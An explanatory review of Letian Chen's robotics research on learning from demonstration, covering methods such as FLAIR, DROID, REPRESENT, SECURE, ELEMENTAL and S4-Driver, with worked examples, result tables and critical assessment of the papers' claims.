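Paleja and colleagues avoided the need for labels in a different way. Chen was third of the four authors on this paper, which is about imitating how people schedule work. Their model represents each person by a short list of numbers and learns those numbers along with a decision tree that everyone shares. For a new person, it adjusts only the numbers. On an artificial scheduling task, it predicted 96% of decisions correctly, while the best alternative predicted 52%. On a taxi task based on 70 decision rules written by people, the figures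 were 88% and 77%. The model can also be converted into an ordinary yes-or-no tree that a person can read, although this lowered its accuracy on the taxi task to 78%. Twenty university students worked out such a tree's decisions faster and more accurately than a neural network's.

### FLAIR: mixing what the robot already knows

Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, dropped the strategy labels and let demonstrations arrive one at a time. Their method, FLAIR, keeps a stock of prototype policies and handles each new demonstration as follows:

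1. Search for a mixture of the existing policies that reproduces the demonstration.
2. If the best mixture is close enough, store its weights and train nothing new.
3. Otherwise, train a new policy on the demonstration with AIRL.
4. Keep whichever is closer to the demonstration, the new policy or the mixture. If the new policy wins, it joins the stock as a prototype.
5. Update the shared task reward, the strategy rewards and the prototype policies.

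A mixture is a weighted average of the actions that the prototypes would choose:

$$\pi_{w}(s)=\sum_j w_j a_j,\qquad a_j\sim\pi_j(s),\quad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1.$$

Suppose the robot knows topspin and slice, and a new player plays a stroke between the two. At one moment, the topspin policy would turn the wrist by 4° and the slice policy by −2°. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the robot turns it by $0.7\times4+0.3\times(-2)=2.2$°. It repeats this calculation at every step of the stroke. FLAIR then estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of states in the demonstration and in the robot's attempt, which is zero if they match. It does this for many randomly chosen sets of weights and keeps the set with the lowest estimated divergence.

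On the pendulum, the group set the threshold for "close enough" at a divergence of 1.0. If the best mixture has a divergence of 0.8, FLAIR accepts it. If the best is 1.6, FLAIR trains a new policy, which becomes a prototype if its divergence is lower than the mixture's, such as 1.2. If the new policy only reaches 1.9, FLAIR keeps the mixture.

Averaging actions drove the overtaking car into the one in front. FLAIR guards against this by running each mixture before accepting it, and would reject one that looks nothing like the demonstration. This is easy in simulation, where the group allowed up to 2,000 tries per demonstration on the pendulum. But a real car would crash while testing a mixture like the one in the overtaking example.

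The mixture weights also help to train the strategy rewards. If a stroke is 70% topspin, FLAIR adjusts the topspin reward so that the stroke is 0.7 times as probable as a pure topspin stroke. Under maximum-entropy IRL, its total topspin reward should then be lower by $\log(1/0.7)$, or about 0.36. The group presents this rule as a lemma but assumes the key step of the proof, that a mixture weight equals a ratio of probabilities. The rule seems to work in practice, since policies trained with it had 70% better returns than those trained without it.

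### How well does FLAIR work?

The simulated teachers again came from DIAYN. The tests used the pendulum, Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and Bipedal Walker (a two-legged robot). The first three columns of numbers come from experiments with ten demonstrations, and the last from a test with 100.

| Task | Correlation of FLAIR's task reward with true reward | Divergence from demonstrations, AIRL | Divergence from demonstrations, FLAIR | Strategies learned from 100 demonstrations |
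|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.953 | 4.08 | 4.01 | 17 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.614 | 72.0 | 67.2 | 10 |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.582 | 13.0 | 12.1 | 6 |

FLAIR's clearest advantage is speed. Its mixture search needed 77% fewer episodes (practice runs) than AIRL and 79% fewer than MSRD to match a demonstration equally well. These figures understate the difference because the group excluded three of AIRL's ten policies and four of MSRD's, which did not match FLAIR's performance within 10,000 episodes. However, the figures cover only the mixture search, not the training of the prototypes.

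The gain in accuracy was small, with Chen and colleagues reporting that FLAIR's divergence was on average 4% better than AIRL's. But AIRL trained a separate policy for each of the ten demonstrations, while FLAIR used only three to seven strategies, so just matching AIRL's accuracy would have been a good result. On another measure of fit, how probable the policies make the recorded actions, FLAIR did worse than MSRD on Lunar Lander and worse than AIRL on Bipedal Walker. The divergence estimates are also noisy. One estimate on the pendulum was −2.9, although a true KL divergence can't be negative, and that error is much larger than the threshold of 1.0.

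FLAIR's policies also earned higher true scores than the best alternative, by 14% on Lunar Lander and about 80% on the other two tasks. But they averaged −6,347 on Lunar Lander, where a successful landing earns 100 points. Penalties accumulated because the group had turned off the setting that ends a failed run, but a score that low still means the policies often failed.

The test with 100 demonstrations is less demanding than it sounds, because the group made 95 of them by randomly mixing the other five policies. Five prototype strategies and a good search would have been enough. FLAIR used six on Bipedal Walker but 17 on the pendulum. The test shows that the number of prototypes grows slowly when new demonstrators' strategies are mixtures of earlier ones, but because the teachers were simulated, it can't show whether real people's strategies are such mixtures.

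The group's table tennis study with 28 college students gives better evidence. Another student had already demonstrated four prototype strokes: push, slice, topspin and lob. Each participant practised all four and then recorded five repeats of a preferred stroke. The researchers made 20 mixtures and picked the closest and least close matches for each person. They also trained a policy from scratch on each person's demonstrations, limited to 20 practice episodes. In a second session, the participants watched the robot perform all three in random order and rated every stroke.

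| Policy | Task score (16–80) | Style score (24–120) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest mixture | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Least close mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |

The wide gap in style score between the two mixtures suggests that FLAIR's measure of closeness captures differences that people can see. One participant wrote that a stroke "performs my strategy even better than I did", while several called the policies trained from scratch "jerky" or "noisy". FLAIR's advantage in style over training from scratch is much smaller, and its reported $p$-value of 0.032 is again one-tailed. The limit of 20 episodes also favoured FLAIR, because its prototypes had already trained until they converged. Since the participants had just practised the four prototype strokes, they may have chosen styles closer to those strokes than they would have at home.

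Chen and his co-authors name two limitations. If the first few teachers are too alike, FLAIR starts with a biased task reward and a poor set of policies. The learned rewards also keep changing during training, so the robot may forget what it learned from earlier teachers.

A mixture also keeps each action within the range that the prototypes cover, because its weights are positive and add up to 1. *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations* (Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to let robots go further, for instance to run at 4 metres per second after seeing only 1 and 3. Chen was third of the five authors. The method adapts MSRD's split by dividing a classifier into a shared part and a penalised individual part. It uses the shared part to find the situations that matter for the task, and the robot explores new behaviour mainly in those situations.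 Across three simulated tasks, the method came about 21% closer than the alternatives to behaviour that the demonstrations had left out, though behaviour in these tasks varied along only one dimension, such as speed. It also produced the most varied successful strokes in simulated table tennis, using real human demonstrations.

### DROID: learning without practice

MSRD and FLAIR both let the robot practise, which is impossible for a rover on Mars. *DROID*, a 2023 paper with Jayanthi and Chen as joint first authors, starts from AVRIL, an existing method that learns a reward and a Q-function together from recordings alone. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the policy picks the action with the highest value. The reward and the Q-function must agree, because the reward for a step is the current Q-value minus the discounted Q-value of the next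 step. With $\gamma=0.99$, a fall in Q-value from 10 to 9 implies a reward of $10-0.99\times9=1.09$.

DROID splits both into a shared part and a part for each strategy:

$$R_i=R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{S-}i},\qquad Q_i=Q_{\text{task}}+Q_{\text{S-}i}.$$

DROID penalises the strategy parts of both $Q$ and $R$, so that what the teachers have in common moves into the shared parts. Splitting $Q$ as well as $R$ lets people with very few recordings benefit directly from everyone else's decisions. Recordings of experts rarely show what happens after a bad move, so DROID also keeps the reward for untried actions close to a cautious default and raises the reward for actions the experts took.

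The team, which included researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, collected routes that 37 human planners had drawn for the Curiosity rover on 154 Martian days. For each problem, the algorithm takes a height map, a start and a goal, and chooses waypoints from a grid of 4,096 points. It evaluates routes by nine features, such as roughness, tilt and missing map data, which the team drew up after interviews with planners, scientists and engineers. Like MSRD, DROID needs strategy labels, and here the team treated each planner as a separate strategy.

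It is less clear whether the planners have different styles. The team found significant differences between seven of the 666 possible pairs of planners, and five of those seven involved the same person. Planners also worked on different terrain, which accounts for some of the variation. But each planner contributed only two to five days, so the test could easily have missed real differences.

On days held out from training, DROID's routes ended 0.277 units from the goal on average, compared with 2.755 for the best alternative. They were also 21% closer to the planners' routes by a measure of the distance between whole paths. But DROID's waypoints were 6.407 units from the planners' waypoints, slightly worse than one alternative's 6.082. The waypoint measure matters because the algorithm is given the goal, and a planner's judgement shows mainly in how the rover gets there. DROID had done much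 better on this measure on the training days (4.592 against 7.580), so much of what it learned about individual choices did not carry over to new terrain. Jayanthi and colleagues acknowledge that nine features may not cover everything a planner considers, and that DROID assumes each planner's preferences stay the same.

### REPRESENT: teachers who differ and make mistakes

All of these methods assume that the teachers are good at the task. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, combined MSRD with SSRR to remove this assumption. Their method, REPRESENT, first uses SSRR to fit a separate curve $\sigma_i$ of score against noise level $\eta$ for each strategy. It then trains a shared task reward and the strategy rewards together, so that their sum matches each strategy's curve:

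$$L_{\text{SSRR}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_0(s_t,a_t)+\tilde R_i(s_t,a_t)\big)-\sigma_i(\eta)\right)^2\right].$$

The training also includes MSRD's penalty on the strategy rewards and a term adapted from FLAIR that should make each strategy's reward score the other strategies lower. (The published formula for this last term would pull the scores together instead, so it may contain a misprint.)

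On Hopper, pooling demonstrations of two strategies made SSRR's learned reward less accurate. Its correlation with the true reward was 0.933 and 0.916 when SSRR learned from the two strategies separately, but 0.578 when it learned from both at once. REPRESENT's shared reward had a correlation of 0.949. The table shows the true scores of policies trained for each strategy, averaged over five trials.

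| Task and strategy | Demonstrations | MSRD | SSRR | REPRESENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, first | 1,198 | 1,149 | 1,188 | 1,316 |
| Hopper, second | 1,588 | 1,443 | 1,563 | 2,893 |
| HalfCheetah, first | 1,243 | 1,201 | −256 | 3,930 |
| HalfCheetah, second | 1,173 | 1,410 | 2,014 | 3,861 |

MSRD mostly performs about as well as its demonstrators, as expected of a method that assumes they are good. SSRR's results are more surprising, because it beat the demonstrations in only one of the four cases, whereas in 2020 its policies scored nearly three times as much as the demonstrations on both robots. The demonstrations were different this time, so SSRR's success seems to depend heavily on which ones it learns from.

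Training on REPRESENT's shared reward alone does not always produce the best policy, either. On Hopper, a policy trained this way scored 1,692, while the second strategy's policy scored 2,893. Adding a third strategy on HalfCheetah lowered the scores for the first two to 2,279 and 3,221, still well above the demonstrations. Xue and colleagues list scaling to more strategies as future work, along with testing on a physical robot and removing the need for strategy labels.

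In the one test with human data, experimenters moved a kettle with a simulated arm, which they steered by keyboard, either pushing the kettle's body or holding its handle. The score is the negative of the distance from the target, added up over time, so scores closer to zero are better. The policies that kept each style improved on their demonstrations by about 1% (from −122.9 to −121.9) and 3% (from −174.5 to −169.2). The policy trained on the shared reward, which didn't keep either style, scored better than both, at −106.5.

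## How did user-defined safety, language models and driving enter his work?

Suppose several people have taught a robot to put a cup of coffee on a desk. Their demonstrations show where the cup should go, but not how close it may come to someone's arm on the way, because careful teachers stay well clear of that limit. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, let users show the robot the limit directly. In their method, SECURE, users demonstrate safe states and also states that they consider nearly dangerous. (Yue Yang, Chen and Zulfiqar Zaidi contributed equally to the paper.)

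### SECURE: a boundary learned from users

SECURE turns these examples into a control barrier function, a tool that engineers use to keep machines within safe limits. The function $h$ gives every state a number, which is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is dangerous. An action that takes the robot from state $s$ to state $s'$ is acceptable if

$$\frac{h(s')-h(s)}{\Delta t}+\alpha(h(s))\ge 0,$$

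where $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The first term is the rate at which the safety margin changes. The condition therefore lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, and not at all once it reaches zero.

For example, a robot's hand might move in a straight line towards a person who wants it to stay at least 20 cm away. Let $h$ be the distance in centimetres minus 20, let $\alpha(h)=h$, and let each step last 0.2 seconds. The condition then becomes $h(s')\ge 0.8\,h(s)$, so the hand can use up at most a fifth of the remaining margin per step. It may come at most 6 cm closer in a step from 50 cm away and at most 1 cm closer from 25 cm away, and it never crosses the 20 cm line. A rule that only forbids negative $h$ could act too late, since a fast car might reach the boundary with no room left to brake.

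Engineers usually write $h$ by hand. SECURE instead trains a neural network to give positive values to the safe examples and negative values to the nearly dangerous ones. Nobody has to demonstrate a collision, because the nearly dangerous states are meant to form a layer that the robot must cross before reaching a dangerous one.

AIRL supplies the policy, and SECURE filters its actions. At each step, the filter samples a batch of actions from the policy, predicts where each one leads and checks the condition. If a tenth or fewer pass, it samples more widely. It then averages the acceptable actions to stay close to the policy. Averaging a left swerve and a right swerve may produce a straight path that fails the condition, so the filter also checks the average and, if it fails, uses the nearest acceptable action.

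### Did the filter prevent accidents?

The group tested SECURE on two simulated tasks. In the demolition derby, a car has to reach a target among 16 other cars that move at random. In the pushing task, a robot arm has to move a top-heavy block without knocking it over. The researchers also had a real robot arm cut tofu with a knife while a person's arm got in the way. The table shows how often each method completed the task and how often something dangerous happened.

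| Task | Behavioural cloning: success / danger | AIRL: success / danger | SECURE: success / danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demolition derby | 17.9% / 65.7% | 46.8% / 75.4% | 49.2% / 4.2% |
| Block pushing | 22.7% / 72.3% | 52.9% / 31.3% | 96.6% / 0.0% |
| Kitchen cutting | 70% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 90% / 0% |

A run can count as both successful and dangerous. AIRL's success and danger rates in the derby add up to 122%, so at least 22% of its runs reached the target but put the car in danger. SECURE reached the target about as often but had far fewer dangerous runs.

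The kitchen figures come from only ten runs per method, and the abstract's 12.5% gain in task completion is one extra success. The difference in safety is much more convincing. The training data included recordings in which the robot paused until a person's arm had moved away, yet the robot trained with AIRL still hit the arm in every run. However, ten runs without a collision are statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%.

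Georgia Tech's abstract of Chen's dissertation describes the method as shielding a policy "from ever taking unsafe actions". Mathematically, this is guaranteed only if the learned function is right about every state, the predictions of where actions lead are accurate, and the robot always has an acceptable action available. A network trained on examples can't guarantee the first condition. When the group tested the learned boundary on a task with a known correct one, it classed 4.1% of the unsafe states as safe. In the derby, 4.2% of runs were still dangerous. The paper makes a weaker claim than the dissertation abstract, offering "empirical safety assurances rather than absolute safety guarantees".

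The boundary can also fail badly if users supply too few unsafe examples. Yang and colleagues report in the paper's supplement that SECURE still worked in the derby with half as many unsafe examples as safe ones. With a quarter as many, the network classed every unsafe test state as safe, and the collision rate rose to 73.7%, about the same as with no filter. SECURE still worked in block pushing at that ratio, but with one unsafe example for every ten safe ones, the block fell in 37% of runs.

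The group also concludes that SECURE is robust even when half the labels are wrong. The results don't support this for block pushing, where flipping a quarter of the labels cut the success rate from 99.3% to 32.0%. In the derby, flipping half the labels raised the collision rate only from 3.3% to 5.3%. The derby result is puzzling, because randomly flipping half of a balanced set of labels should leave no information about which states are safe.

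Twelve people then used SECURE on the coffee task, each guiding the robot's arm through it five times. The researchers replayed the movement and paused it at four points. At each pause, the participant showed safe and unsafe positions for their own arm and safe and unsafe tilts for the cup. Collecting these safety examples took 45 to 60 minutes. In a second session, participants fetched a book while the robot served the coffee.

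The best-rated version combined a policy trained on everyone's demonstrations with a boundary trained on the participant's own, though the differences in ratings were not statistically significant. That combination fits Chen's stated aim for personalised LfD. One participant said a personal boundary was "exactly how I defined my comfort zone", while another felt the robot with the pooled boundary was aiming the cup at their face. All four versions used the filter, so the study can't show how much safer the filter made people feel.

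### ELEMENTAL: choosing features with a language model

SECURE users can show a robot what to avoid, but they can't explain in words what matters about the task. Language models can make use of such explanations. EUREKA, a system from 2023, has a language model write an entire reward function from a text description. Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2024), in *ELEMENTAL*, argue that these models are good at identifying what matters in a task but poor at deciding how much each part matters. Their system therefore uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to choose the features of the reward, and IRL to set their weights:

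$$R_\theta(s)=\theta_1\phi_1(s)+\theta_2\phi_2(s)+\cdots+\theta_n\phi_n(s).$$

Each feature $\phi_i$ is a measurable property of the state, such as forward speed, and $\theta_i$ is its weight. Limiting the reward to a few relevant features also reduces reward ambiguity, because fewer rewards can then explain the same demonstration. The system works in a loop:

1. The vision-language model receives the simulator's code, a description of the task and pictures of a demonstration. It writes a Python function that calculates the features.
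2. IRL gives the features equal weights, trains a policy and compares the robot's behaviour with the demonstrations. It adjusts the weights and repeats the process.
3. The model receives each feature's total in the demonstrations and in the robot's runs, and uses the differences to revise the features. The system then returns to step 2.

If $\Phi_D$ and $\Phi_\pi$ are the lists of average feature totals for the demonstrations and the robot, the weight update in step 2 is

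$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\frac{\Phi_D-\Phi_\pi}{\lVert\Phi_D-\Phi_\pi\rVert_1},$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values. The algorithm then rescales the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. Suppose the two features are forward speed and body height, with totals of 100 and 60 in the demonstrations and 40 and 80 in the robot's runs. The differences are 60 and −20, which become 0.75 and −0.25 after division by 80. With a step size of 0.2, the weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.65 and 0.45, or 0.59 and 0.41 after rescaling. The robot now has more reason to move forward.

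The loop can miss problems because the totals cover only the features the model has already proposed. If no feature measures whether a foot drags on the ground, the totals may match even when the robot drags its foot.

### How well did ELEMENTAL work?

Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine tasks in IsaacGym, a robot simulator, with GPT-4o as the vision-language model. Each task had five demonstrations. The table gives the best result from three training runs and the result of reinforcement learning with the simulator's own reward. Higher scores are better.

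| Task | EUREKA | ELEMENTAL | Simulator's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 215.91 | 233.92 | 260.14 |
| Ball Balance | 454.18 | 464.40 | 461.90 |
| Quadcopter | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| Franka Cabinet | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Ant | 6.88 | 8.49 | 7.00 |
| Humanoid | 3.78 | 4.70 | 5.07 |
| Anymal | −4.24 | −0.83 | −0.03 |
| Allegro Hand | 11.12 | 22.97 | 23.70 |
| Shadow Hand | 0.00 | 2.71 | 0.15 |

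ELEMENTAL beat EUREKA on every task except Quadcopter, by 42.3% on average. This average counts Shadow Hand as a 100% improvement, because EUREKA produced no working reward function there in six attempts. Without that task, the average is about 35%. Behavioural cloning did reasonably well on the two simplest tasks, and IRL without the model's features failed on most tasks. ELEMENTAL took 168 minutes per task, compared with 68 for EUREKA.

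The researchers also checked whether GPT-4o might have memorized IsaacGym's published rewards. They changed the Ant task by reversing the order of the state variables, reducing gravity or making the robot run backwards. ELEMENTAL's lead over EUREKA was 23% on the original task and 42%, 34% and 65% on the three variants. The paper reports an average of 41.3% across all four tasks. The larger leads on the variants are consistent with EUREKA relying partly on memory, but ELEMENTAL also had demonstrations to learn from, while EUREKA had only text.

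How much the pictures help is less clear. Without them, ELEMENTAL's score fell to zero on Franka Cabinet, in which an arm opens a cabinet, and to 0.03 on Shadow Hand. But when the researchers replaced the good demonstration with pictures of random behaviour, ELEMENTAL still scored 2.33 on Shadow Hand, and its score of 269.46 on Cartpole was higher than with the right pictures. Picking the best of three runs makes small differences hard to interpret and, like the selection of SSRR's rewards, requires a known score.

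The dissertation abstract describes users correcting the robot themselves, but the revision loop in the ELEMENTAL paper is automatic, and the paper mentions user feedback as possible future work. The demonstrations came from policies trained with reinforcement learning, and for manipulation tasks, robotics experts picked the four frames to show the model. Chen and his co-authors also acknowledge that ELEMENTAL depends on high-quality demonstrations, a requirement that SSRR was designed to remove.

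### Helping people give better demonstrations

Another way to deal with poor demonstrations is to help people improve them. In *Teaching the Teacher*, a paper from the 2026 HRI conference, Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues tested a system that gives people feedback while they teach. Chen is eighth of the paper's ten authors, and his author ID matches the one on the SECURE paper.

A user first divides a job, such as mixing potting soil, into skills like "go to the sand bucket". The user gets feedback on this list from a language model before demonstrating anything, then guides the robot's arm through each skill once. An augmented-reality headset shows an animated robot performing the learned skills, including on objects other than the one demonstrated.

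Forty-eight people, in four groups of 12, taught a robot to set a table and mix soil. Everyone could replay the learned skills on the real robot. When that was their only feedback, the robot completed 19% of its tasks on average, measured by the checkpoints it reached. It completed 31% when people also had the language model, 32% with the headset and 56% with both. People with both also predicted the robot's performance better than those with neither, but spent longer teaching.

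The language model also commented on individual demonstrations, using pictures of them, but this didn't help, and the model sometimes misidentified objects or described ones that weren't there. Moorman and colleagues left these comments out of the system they recommend, but the group with both kinds of feedback received them, so the study didn't test the system in its recommended form.

### S4-Driver: learning from driving logs

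By the time Chen finished his doctorate, he had also worked on autonomous driving, which offered far more data but no individual user to teach the robot. In *S4-Driver*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to plan a car's path. Chen is eighth of the twelve authors, and the paper lists him as a Georgia Tech student who did the work as a Waymo intern.

S4-Driver takes images from cameras around the car, the car's recent positions, speeds and accelerations, and one of six navigation commands, such as "do left turn". It first predicts whether the car will stay still, keep its speed, accelerate or slow down, then writes the car's future positions as text.

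Many earlier systems needed people to label the cars, pedestrians and lanes in the training data. S4-Driver instead learns from the path the car took, which is already in the log. A simple rule calculates the correct speed decision from the same path. The approach amounts to behavioural cloning with a very large model, except that it predicts positions rather than steering and pedal commands.

S4-Driver is built on PaLI, a model that learned mainly from flat images and has trouble with distances. It therefore divides the space around the car into small boxes, finds where each box would appear in the camera images and collects the matching visual information. Most boxes contain only air or distant buildings, so the system learns to keep the ones that matter for planning.

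S4-Driver also generates several possible paths and averages them, because the model is otherwise too confident in simple behaviour such as staying still. This improved its scores, but averaging a path that overtakes a car on the left with one that overtakes on the right could produce a path into the car. SECURE checks its averaged action before using it, but S4-Driver's formula includes no such check.

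The main test used 103,000 driving scenarios, or 574 hours of data. The table shows the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded positions over five seconds. More than 70% of the samples show a car driving straight or stopping, so the second column gives equal weight to each of seven types of behaviour, including turns.

| Planner | Average error | Error with behaviours weighted equally |
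|---|---|---|
| PaLI without the changes | 0.798 | 1.069 |
| MotionLM | 0.697 | 0.978 |
| S4-Driver | 0.693 | 0.928 |
| S4-Driver, pretrained on more Waymo logs | 0.655 | 0.830 |

MotionLM, an earlier Waymo model, received processed information about roads and other vehicles instead of raw images, so the comparison is between models with different inputs. The extra logs helped most with the less common behaviours, which supports the case for training without human labels.

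Xie and colleagues report that S4-Driver outperforms all earlier methods on nuScenes, a smaller public dataset, but only the version pretrained on the larger dataset did so, with an average error of 0.31 metres. The version trained on nuScenes alone had an error of 0.38, worse than OmniDrive at 0.33 and VAD at 0.37, though both used human labels.

In all these tests, the model predicts a path but never drives. A sensible plan can lose points because it differs from what the car did, and the tests don't measure whether small errors build up once the model controls the car. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a more recent driving model, was also tested in closed-loop simulation, where the planner's choices affect what happens next. S4-Driver's results also don't show how Waymo's cars perform on the road. S4-Driver uses only cameras, while Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, presents a company model that also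 uses lidar and radar.

The bibliography *Letian Chen*, which runs to April 2026, lists no Waymo paper after S4-Driver. It doesn't include MAGNIFIED, his 2026 paper on the same kind of planning.

### What changed with the move to driving

Both lines of work involve learning from recorded behaviour, and both ELEMENTAL and S4-Driver use a vision-language model's existing knowledge. But S4-Driver doesn't infer a reward or aim to outperform the recorded driving. Unlike FLAIR, it doesn't build a separate policy for each style. The navigation command specifies the direction, but the model has to account for any other differences between drivers. DROID also learned from recordings alone, but used them to infer what individual rover planners wanted.

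SECURE needs examples of undesirable states, and Yang and colleagues say that collecting them could put people at risk in driving. S4-Driver, by contrast, has no explicit safety boundary and learns caution only from how the recorded cars behaved.
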